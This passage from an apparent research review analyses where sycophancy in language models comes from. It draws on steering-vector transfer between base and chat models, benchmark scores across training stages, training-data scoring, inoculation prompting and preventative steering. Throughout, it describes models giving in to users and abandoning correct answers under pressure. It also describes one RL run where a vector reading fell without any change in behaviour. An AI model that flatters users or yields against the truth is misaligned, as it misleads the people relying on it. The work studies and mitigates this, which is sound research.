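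Instruction vectors taken from base models were generally much less effective than those taken from post-trained models. However, when Davidson and colleagues gave each base model the vector from its post-trained version, accuracy rose substantially in three of them and came close to the post-trained model's accuracy with the same vector. The base models could evidently do the task once a vector specified it, but they were bad at working out the task from an instruction.

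The comparison's fixed depth exaggerates the weakness of the Llama-3.1-8B base model's own vector, which did better at other depths. Transfer failed in the Llama-3.2 base models, where the post-trained vectors had little effect or did slight harm. But the 3-billion-parameter base model's own instruction vectors did work, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that the receiving model is unable to use instruction vectors or lacks a working direction of its own.

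In OLMo-2, instruction vectors extracted from the SFT model worked better than those from the base model, and those from the DPO model worked better still. The final training stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference. If sycophancy works similarly, a vector extracted from a chat model could be much stronger than one from its base model, even though both models respond equally well to the chat model's vector.

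With tool calling, the base models' own vectors were again weaker. Wu and colleagues counted how often steering produced the first word of the intended tool's name. For Gemma 3 4B, the rate was 83% in the chat model and 48% in the base model. The gap was narrower for Llama-3.1-8B (81% and 66%) and Gemma 3 27B (100% and 84%). They steered each model with its own vectors, so the figures don't show what a chat model's vector would do in the base model. They also steered at the last layer, where a vector acts directly on the choice of output word. The chat models' vectors were 1.5 to 1.9 times as closely aligned with the output weights for the intended name as the base models' vectors were, so part of the gap may come from how well the vectors promote a word.

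Wu and colleagues exchanged vectors between the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 4B to read the models, but not to steer them. They identified the tool a request called for by finding the nearest tool vector. At two middle layers, vectors from the other model were 78–93% as accurate as the model's own, in both directions. The exchange worked much less well when each model had its own prompt template instead of a shared one. A small text encoder given only the request identified the tool more accurately than any of these readings. The vectors could therefore have transferred so well because both models represent what the request is about, rather than because they choose tools in the same way.

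A direction can also come from a model in which it has almost no effect on the behaviour in question. Sun and colleagues took addressee features from base models and tested them on a binary version of their MMLU test. Adding the feature moved the chat models towards the sycophantic answer, Llama by 1.80 logits and Gemma by 5.22, while the base models moved slightly the other way, by 0.02 and 0.09 logits. In the calculation above, g was close to zero before post-training and large afterwards. The transfer from base to chat succeeded, but the chat models can't have inherited the feature's influence on sycophancy, because it had no such influence in the base models.

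### The two directions of transfer

These results make it easier to say what each direction of transfer can show.

When a base model's vector works in the chat model, a direction that existed before post-training can influence the chat model's behaviour. To conclude that the direction had the same function before post-training, one must also show that it works in the base model. The OLMo-3 sycophancy vectors do work in the base model, but Sun's addressee features do not.

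When a chat model's steering vector works in the base model, the base model's later layers can already turn the added vector into the behaviour. Post-training therefore didn't have to create that ability, although it may have created whatever produces the direction in the chat model. If the transfer fails, post-training may have created the ability or moved the direction, or the vector may depend on something else that the base model lacks.

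Refusal transfers better from chat to base, while factual knowledge and the vectors for mathematical reasoning transfer better from base to chat. To test mathematical reasoning, Sinii and colleagues trained one vector for every layer of each model and then swapped the sets. The table gives the gain in accuracy as a share of what the receiving model gains from its own vectors.

| Pair of models | Base vectors in the chat model | Chat vectors in the base model |
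|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 28% |

One possible reason is that training produces vectors that supply whatever the model lacks. A vector trained on a base model has to help it start a solution sensibly as well as do the mathematics, and the extra help doesn't harm a chat model. A chat model already gives orderly answers, so vectors trained on it leave out help that the base model needs.

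The percentages may also exaggerate the asymmetry, because each is a share of the gain from that model's own vectors, and those gains can differ. Suppose the base model's own vectors add 25 points and the chat model's add 8. The 36% for Qwen2.5-7B would then be a gain of 9 points in the base model, and the 55% a gain of only 4.4 points in the chat model.

Some steering vectors made a related model worse, even at a skill that both models had. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the Qwen2.5-7B base model 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but they lowered the chat model's accuracy, for a score of −34%.

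Trained vectors also show how much steering depends on the receiving model. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained one constant vector per layer, which shifts the model's activations the same way for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this worked as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method whose effect can vary with the input. They repeated the comparison on checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, including a test that trained the model to write in 42 scripts, such as Thai. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA produced at least 40 of the scripts, while constant vectors produced only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, constant vectors produced 38 to 41. A constant vector seems to work only after pretraining has given the network the means to respond to it, so a successful transfer into a base model is evidence about that base model.

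An exception is information that the vector itself can hold. Gröger and colleagues also trained constant vectors on an arbitrary table of word pairs, which no model could have learned in pretraining. These vectors again did as well as LoRA. They supplied the table's entries to a model that could already use a table. For a vector from a chat model, it may likewise be unclear how much of the resulting behaviour comes from the vector and how much from the base model.

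### The missing test for sycophancy

The sycophancy transfers in Llama 2, OLMo-3 and Apertus all go from the base model to the chat model. None of these studies reports adding a chat model's sycophancy vector to its base model. Sun and colleagues come closest, since they steer both kinds of model and measure sycophancy in each, but the feature they use in both comes from the base model.

This makes the inherited vector's partial effect in OLMo-3 hard to interpret, because two different directions within a single model can produce a similar partial effect. Baez and colleagues found nearly perpendicular vectors for facts and opinions in Llama's chat model. The fact vector moved the rate of giving in on opinions over a range about a third as wide as the opinion vector did. The opinion vector moved the rate of giving in on facts over a range of 11 points, half as wide as the fact vector did.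 The comparison with OLMo-3 is rough, because these ranges cover many steering strengths and the OLMo-3 figures come from one. Still, a third of the effect is not evidence that the base and chat models share one direction.

A partial effect also doesn't rule out a shared direction that post-training has rotated somewhat. When Gröger and colleagues rotated their trained vectors away from the original direction, at least 90% of the effect remained up to 34 degrees (cosine 0.83), and half remained up to 50 degrees (cosine 0.64). Character trait vectors lost their effect at smaller angles when rotated towards another trait's vector, with half of it gone beyond 26 degrees (cosine 0.90). The loss in OLMo-3 therefore depends on which way the direction moved as well as how far.

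The extraction method could also account for some of the loss. On four traits, vectors trained by Gröger and colleagues scored 0.45 for making models follow the intended behaviour, while the best of three standard extraction methods, including difference of means, scored 0.20. A weak vector may be a poor estimate of a direction that the model would respond to strongly.

A chat-to-base test would supply the missing comparison. It would have to test the chat model's vector in both models on the same scale, with the strength set relative to the length of each model's activations. Base models often write poor replies, so the test should measure the probability of an agreeing answer, as in Sun and colleagues' one-word verdicts, and both models should read the same template. The test should also include a version of the vector with its output words removed, and half of the users should hold negative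 opinions.

If the chat model's vector shifted the base model about as much as it shifts the chat model, the base model would already have everything needed to respond to that direction, and post-training would mainly have changed how often the network produces it. If the chat model's vector had little effect in the base model while the base model's own vector still worked, the chat model's vector would contain something the base model cannot use. The extra two-thirds of the effect in OLMo-3 would then come at least partly from post-training, and a better method of extracting vectors from the base model would not recover all of it.

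## Whether a shared representation shows where sycophancy comes from

Suppose that a base model and its chat model do share a sycophancy direction. It takes a further argument to conclude that the chat model's sycophancy comes from pretraining:

1. The base model already has the direction.
2. The chat model's own sycophancy runs through that direction.
3. Post-training changed only how strongly the network uses it.
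4. So the chat model's disposition to be sycophantic comes from pretraining.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises. All three are true in the earlier calculation with w and g, but there the user's opinion added 0.05 logits to the agreeing answer in the base model and 1 logit in the chat model. Post-training therefore produced 95% of the opinion's effect on the chat model's answer.

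The argument conflates the origins of a representation, a mechanism and a tendency. The representation is the direction. The mechanism is the parts of the model that detect the user's opinion, produce the direction and use it to generate an answer that agrees. The tendency is how often the model gives in to users. Most of the tendency could come from post-training even if the representation and most of the mechanism come from pretraining.

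Moskvoretskii and colleagues write that post-training "inherits a direction", and their transfer tests support this claim about the representation. Their summary, "Pretraining sets the persona", is a stronger claim because they define a persona as a behavioural disposition, and the tests do not support it.

### Testing the premises on three open model families

The best-supported premise is that the base model has the direction. The OLMo-3 vectors came from stories about a flatterer, but *Don't Blame The Preferences*, by Yang, Zehr and colleagues, found directions in base models using questions in which a user states an opinion. The paper covers OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B (whose base is Llama-3.1-8B) and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B. Yang and colleagues used CAA on 450 questions, with the agreeing answer listed as A in half of them. Each base model's prompt began with five solved examples that alternated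 between agreeing and disagreeing answers, so they showed the format without favouring agreement.

A second set of questions gave nearly the same direction as the first in every model, with cosines of 0.89 to 0.96. Steering also changed the base models' answers, but only SmolLM3's base model shifted substantially both toward and away from agreeing. Its log-odds of agreeing rose by up to 0.59 and fell by up to 0.55. In OLMo 3's base model, they rose by at most 0.10 and fell by up to 1.03.

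There is much less evidence that the chat model's sycophancy depends on a direction inherited from the base model. If it does, subtracting that direction should remove the sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tried this in the final models on 20 prompts that seek approval for a bad idea, such as proposing marriage during the vows at a friend's wedding. The table shows the average sycophancy scores, out of 100, given by a judge model.

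| Final model | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |

Only OLMo 3's drop is clearly larger than the uncertainty. In the other two models, adding the direction had about four times the effect of subtracting it, so it can produce far more sycophancy than it normally seems to account for. But the models weren't very sycophantic to begin with, so there was little sycophancy to remove. The test is also biased towards the inheritance view, because each direction came from the final model. The test would support the premise only if the base model's direction did at least as well.

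A larger drop in sycophancy would still leave its source unclear. The role vectors that Kelkar and colleagues tested reduced sycophancy even though they weren't extracted for that purpose, so steering can counteract a behaviour without changing whatever normally produces it.

### Sycophancy scores at each stage

Yang and colleagues also measured the tendency, using three benchmarks on every released stage of the three families.

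SycEval starts with 500 maths and 500 medical questions. When the model answers correctly, the user proposes a wrong answer, either without support or backed by a claim of expertise, an invented explanation or an invented paper. The same claims also appear as notes before the question. The score is the share of these challenges that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. The opinion test uses Anthropic's opinion questions, as the Llama 2 experiments did, and counts how often the reply sides with the user, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT scores personal advice for emotional validation, indirectness and uncritical acceptance of the person's premise.

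| Benchmark | Family | Base | SFT | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
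| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT model's score is at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy, which is a reasonable reading for these models.

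The 92% is a limited measure of SFT's contribution because it includes the base model's score. By the same measure, the base models score 78–88% as high as the preference-trained models on opinions and 123–137% as high on SycEval. The gains between stages are more informative. Tülu 3's opinion score rose by 19.9 points from the base model to the preference-trained one, with over a third of that gain coming during DPO. OLMo 3's rose by 21.9 points overall, with more than half coming during RLVR, which doesn't use human preferences directly.

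The benchmarks also differ on when sycophancy arises in training. ELEPHANT results suggest that SFT creates most of it. On the opinion benchmark, base models already score well above neutral, and post-training roughly doubles that gap. SycEval results suggest that base models are the most sycophantic of all.

The prompts probably explain much of the SycEval result. A chat model receives the user's challenge as an ordinary message, while a base model receives a transcript that ends with the label "Revised Answer:". Text after such a label usually contains a different answer. The base models also replaced wrong answers with right ones in 65–73% of challenges, about as often as they gave up right ones, so they seem to have followed whichever answer came last.

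SFT lowered SycEval scores overall, but its effect differed by subject. In all three families, it made models less likely to give up correct answers in maths (from 55–77% to 28–47%) and more likely to do so in medicine (from 61–84% to 80–87%). Perhaps the SFT models can rework a maths problem after a challenge but have no comparable way to check a medical fact. SFT therefore seems to have made models more likely to yield when they can't easily verify the answer.

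The base models' ELEPHANT scores are also uncertain because of malformed text. A judge found only 15–48% of their replies coherent and responsive, and the table counts only those. Including all replies would lower the base averages by 10 to 16 points. The coherent replies may not be typical, but SFT raises the scores substantially whether or not the other replies are included.

In another ELEPHANT test, models give a one-word verdict on people whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong. SmolLM3's base model found them not in the wrong 0.2% of the time, and OLMo 3's did so 99.7% of the time. Each model gave almost everyone the same label, so neither figure measures deference. Older evidence on base models also conflicts. Yao and colleagues note that an early finding of sycophancy in pretrained models didn't replicate on OpenAI's base models.

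Prompt format can also hide an existing tendency. When OLMo 3's base and final models had to choose a letter on 300 held-out opinion questions, both gave the user's answer an average probability of 0.80. In free-form replies, the base model sided with the user 71.6% of the time and the final model 93.5%. Post-training evidently changed OLMo 3's free-form replies to opinion questions much more than its letter choices.

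### Scoring the training data against the direction

To see which data might teach sycophancy, Yang and colleagues ran samples of each stage's training data through the final model and measured how far the activations lay along its sycophancy direction:

s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · d

Here ā(x) is the average activation at one layer over the tokens of example x, μ is the average over the whole sample of training data, and d is the direction scaled to length 1. The averages include only the assistant's replies in chat data but every token in pretraining text. With the invented direction d = (0.6, 0.8) from earlier, suppose μ = (2, 2) and a reply has ā(x) = (4, 3). The difference is (2, 1), so the reply scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

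| Family | Pretraining text | SFT data | Preference data | SFT examples seen per preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | −0.069 | +0.025 | +0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 | −0.077 | +0.052 | +0.066 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 | −0.034 | +0.014 | +0.001 | 7 |

(The pretraining data for Llama-3.1 aren't public, so the Tülu 3 figure comes from similar web and maths text.)

The last column counts an example each time it is repeated in training. SmolLM3 was trained on 1.44 million SFT examples five times each, or 7.2 million in all, and on 169,000 preference pairs once. SFT and preference data have similar average scores in two of the families, and SFT supplies far more examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family are also SFT data. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophantic text during SFT.

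Exposure is a poor measure of influence, though, because preference training works on the difference between the chosen and rejected replies. The chosen replies scored higher in all three families, by 0.020 to 0.025 on average. So preference training favours the direction, and each pair may have more effect than one SFT example. This agrees with an analysis cited by Yao and colleagues, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which replies people preferred in Anthropic's data.

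Counting examples also gives an implausible result for pretraining. Pretraining text is by far the largest body of data and scores below average, so it should make models strongly resistant to sycophancy. The base models' scores of 41–78% don't suggest that. The text scores are measured relative to the average of the sampled data, so a score of zero may not be neutral.

Part of the gap in scores between pretraining and SFT data may come from their format. Yang and colleagues subtract μ to remove the difference between chat and plain text, but this shifts every score equally, so the difference remains. FLAN, an older collection of instruction data, scores +0.122 as chat data in OLMo 3's SFT stage and −0.032 as plain text in mid-training, which suggests how large the effect of format might be. However, the two scores also cover different tokens and possibly different selections from FLAN, so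 format may not explain the whole difference between them.

### Farmers, swimming pools and the word "Agree"

The highest-scoring datasets contain little that looks like sycophancy. In OLMo 3, the top dataset teaches grade-school maths, the second teaches Python, and the third teaches maths again. A typical example from the first is about a beef farmer who doubts a news report about the weight of cows and decides to weigh his own herd. Tülu 3's top dataset includes an example about a man who needs to know the cost of taking three children to the pool. SmolLM3's top dataset consists of summaries, including one of a message from a colleague who is pleased with a project.

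Yang and colleagues point out that high-scoring text tends to contain named people and words such as "glad" and "fun". The direction may therefore respond to a warm, personal style, which sycophantic replies often have but which also appears in unrelated text, such as an arithmetic word problem about a family outing.

In their steering tests, strongly adding the direction to SmolLM3's final model lowered the average probability of the user's answer from 0.83 to 0.65. The model became more likely to answer "Agree" to the statement in the question, even when the user disagreed with it. When the order of the options was reversed, most of this effect followed the word "Agree" rather than its letter. The open-ended prompts couldn't expose this problem because they all ended by asking for agreement.

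*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) raises a similar concern, that its own method could have picked up verbosity, politeness or positivity, but argues that its features do track sycophancy. Comparing warm replies that correct the user with cold replies that agree would test the dataset scores directly. If the warm corrections scored higher, the direction would be poor evidence of where sycophancy comes from.

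The scores can test the premise that post-training changed only the strength of a direction. If that were true, the base and final models should rank the datasets in the same order. Yang and colleagues repeated the scoring with each base model's own direction and activations. Within the SFT data, the rank correlation between the base and final models' scores is 0.92 for OLMo 3, 0.48 for SmolLM3 and 0.11 for Tülu 3, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

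OLMo 3 passes this test well and also has the most complete evidence for inheritance. In Tülu 3, something other than the strength changed. It could be the direction or the way the network represents the texts, since each ranking depends on both. Yang and colleagues don't report the cosine between the base and final directions, which could help distinguish these explanations. A direction that tracks tone could also pass the test, so OLMo 3's result supports continuity but doesn't establish what the direction represents.

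### Preference training upstream of SFT

Even if sycophancy enters at SFT, preference training might still be its source. Other companies' chat models wrote a sizable part of the SFT data for these families, and those models had already been through preference training. A model that imitates their replies could learn the sycophancy that preference training created in them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they cannot measure it.

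It weakens one of their broader conclusions, that developers' choices of data may contribute more to sycophancy than users' preferences do. If the chosen data came from a model that had learned to please people, then both the choice of data and users' preferences contributed.

As a preliminary check, they scored replies that people had written on Reddit and used readers' votes to identify the preferred ones. These scored only 0.006 to 0.010 higher than the others, a quarter to a half of the gap in the models' own preference data, so Reddit votes hardly favour this direction. But the voters were not judging an assistant's replies to their own messages, and the human replies differ in style from the training data. The check is therefore only weak evidence of what preference training did to the models that wrote the SFT data.

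In a better test, one model would write the SFT data twice, once before its preference training and once after. Researchers could then tune one copy of a base model on each set. If only the copy trained on the later set became sycophantic, SFT would have passed on an effect of the first model's preference training.

### Where pretraining ends

The boundary between base model and chat model depends partly on how training stages are labeled. OLMo 3's mid-training data include Tülu 3's SFT dialogues, written out as plain text, along with reasoning produced by other models. The base model is released after mid-training, so anything the network learned from those dialogues counts as pretraining, even though the same dialogues count as post-training in Tülu 3.

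SmolLM3's developers ended the base model at a different point, releasing it before they mid-trained it on reasoning examples and then began SFT. The mid-trained model sided with the user's opinion 96.1% of the time, up from 71.4% in the base model and higher than at any later stage. But mid-training also made the model much less likely to abandon a correct answer, with its SycEval score falling from 65.9% to 24.5%. If the developers had released the mid-trained model as the base model, opinion sycophancy would seem to come entirely from pretraining.

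Finding sycophancy or its representation in a base model may show only that assistant dialogues entered the training data early, which would weaken the argument from inheritance. Qwen2.5, whose base model flips more often than its chat version, may be an example. The objection applies less to the earliest OLMo-3 persona vectors, which come from the first few thousandths of pretraining, long before mid-training, and still steer the final model. It applies more to the base model's tendency to yield in conversation, which Huang and Cai saw rise during mid-training.

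A study of where sycophancy comes from should therefore compare kinds of training data as well as training stages. The most informative control would be a base model trained on the same text with all assistant dialogues removed, including those copied onto the web.

### Training on users who are always right

Comparing checkpoints can show when sycophancy changes, but to find the cause, researchers have to alter the training and see whether the result differs.

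Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, did this with sycophancy, although they started from Gemma 2B Instruct, a chat model. They fine-tuned it on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user always proposes a correct solution and the reply praises the user, confirms the solution and works through the problem. They then gave the model users' wrong solutions and counted how often it confirmed them.

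Training on this data made the model sycophantic, although no reply in it agreed with anything false. A model that always agrees would fit the data as well as one that agrees because the user is right. A search for sycophantic examples in the data could miss a cause like this, since the problem is that no user in it needs correcting.

Wichers and colleagues then changed only the training prompts, adding an instruction such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" and removing it for the test. Most such instructions reduced sycophancy, on the original task and on others. The researchers argue that a model told to agree during training doesn't need to learn to agree without being told. Consistent with this, instructions that produced more sycophancy before training generally prevented more of it afterwards, with a correlation of 0.57.

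The starting weights and the replies were the same in each comparison, so the different tendencies must come from the prompts used in fine-tuning. This is good evidence that later training can set the tendency, whatever representation the model starts with. Huang and Cai found a contrast between two chat models built from Llama-3.1-8B that also supports this.

Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in that instruction made the technique much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise after training but mostly failed to reduce agreement with wrong solutions. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that praise and agreement have separate directions.

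A version that starts from a base model would give better evidence about whether sycophancy is inherited. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen-2-7B, in their experiments on code that cheats its tests, so the approach is practical. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on dialogues in which users are always right, and another on the same dialogues with some mistaken users and polite corrections. If the second copy still gave in to users, its sycophancy would have come from pretraining or from learning to follow instructions at all.

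### Steering during fine-tuning

Runjin Chen and colleagues, who developed persona vectors for chat models, also proposed using them in training, a method called preventative steering. The trainer adds the sycophancy vector to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning is less likely to build it into the weights.

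A simple formula describes the idea. If the training data call for an amount p of the direction and the trainer adds an amount c, the weights only have to learn the difference:

amount left after the vector is removed = p − c

If p is 5 and c is 3, the finished model keeps 2.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on data designed to make them sycophantic, with and without steering. Without steering, fine-tuning brought sycophancy to at least 89% on a judge's scale. With the strongest steering, it was 28% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 60% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 76% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The models' replies stayed coherent, and their MMLU accuracy changed by only a few points.

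Steering can offset sycophancy that the model learns by some other route, so its effect doesn't show that most of the sycophancy Llama learned would normally run through this direction. Suppose the data taught an amount p through this direction and an amount q through other directions with the same effect on replies. If steering offset an amount c, p + q − c would remain, and an observer who saw only the replies couldn't tell p from q.

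Preventative steering can control a tendency without revealing where it came from. In *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi fine-tuned models on harmless data that did not teach sycophancy. Steering during training still lowered the models' sycophancy from its starting level to about zero. In this case p is zero in the formula, so the weights learn −c, a push away from sycophancy that cancels the added vector.

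Tang and colleagues' results have other limits. Each figure comes from a single run, they did not compare the sycophancy vector with a random one, and they guessed the layer for the largest model from the best layer in a smaller one. The vector also evidently affects more than agreement with users, since it changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, by small amounts and in different directions on different benchmarks.

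### Removing the direction before tuning

Deleting the direction avoids the problem of a cancelling push. For a direction d of length 1, an experimenter replaces each activation h with

h − (h · d) d

In the invented example, an activation of (1, 1) scores 1.4 on d = (0.6, 0.8). Deleting its component along d leaves (0.16, −0.12), which scores zero. If the same deletion is applied to every activation, they all score zero on d, however the training changes the weights.

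The experiment would delete the base model's sycophancy direction and keep it deleted during SFT, preference training, and testing of the finished chat model. As controls, other copies of the base model would get the same training with either a random direction or nothing deleted. If only the first copy became much less sycophantic, and it was no worse at other tasks, that would suggest post-training normally depends on the inherited direction to produce sycophancy. This result would support the premise about the chat model's own sycophancy much more strongly than any transfer of steering vectors.

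If the model became just as sycophantic without the direction, the result would be harder to interpret. It would show only that the model can learn sycophancy in another way, and ordinary training might still use the direction when it is available.

*Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, a student project by Carneiro at Stanford, suggests that this could easily happen. During reinforcement learning, Carneiro rewarded the model for a low reading on the sycophancy vector. The reading fell by more than a standard deviation below its starting level, but a judge saw no significant change in how deferential the replies were. Carneiro stresses that the effects were small and came from one model and one task. Rewarding a low reading also favours any change that lowers the reading without making the model less sycophantic, and deletion would not create that pressure.

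Another approach is to leave the direction alone and retrain only the parts of the model that seem to produce sycophancy. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports doing this in a SmolLM model, training only the attention heads that a form of activation patching had linked to sycophancy. On 100 true-or-false questions, sycophancy fell from 24% to 3%. With a different prompt, it fell from 27% to 19%, which was not statistically significant. A few heads can therefore control much of the sycophancy on one kind of prompt. Training the same heads in the base model, before any SFT, would test whether sycophancy returns when post-training begins.
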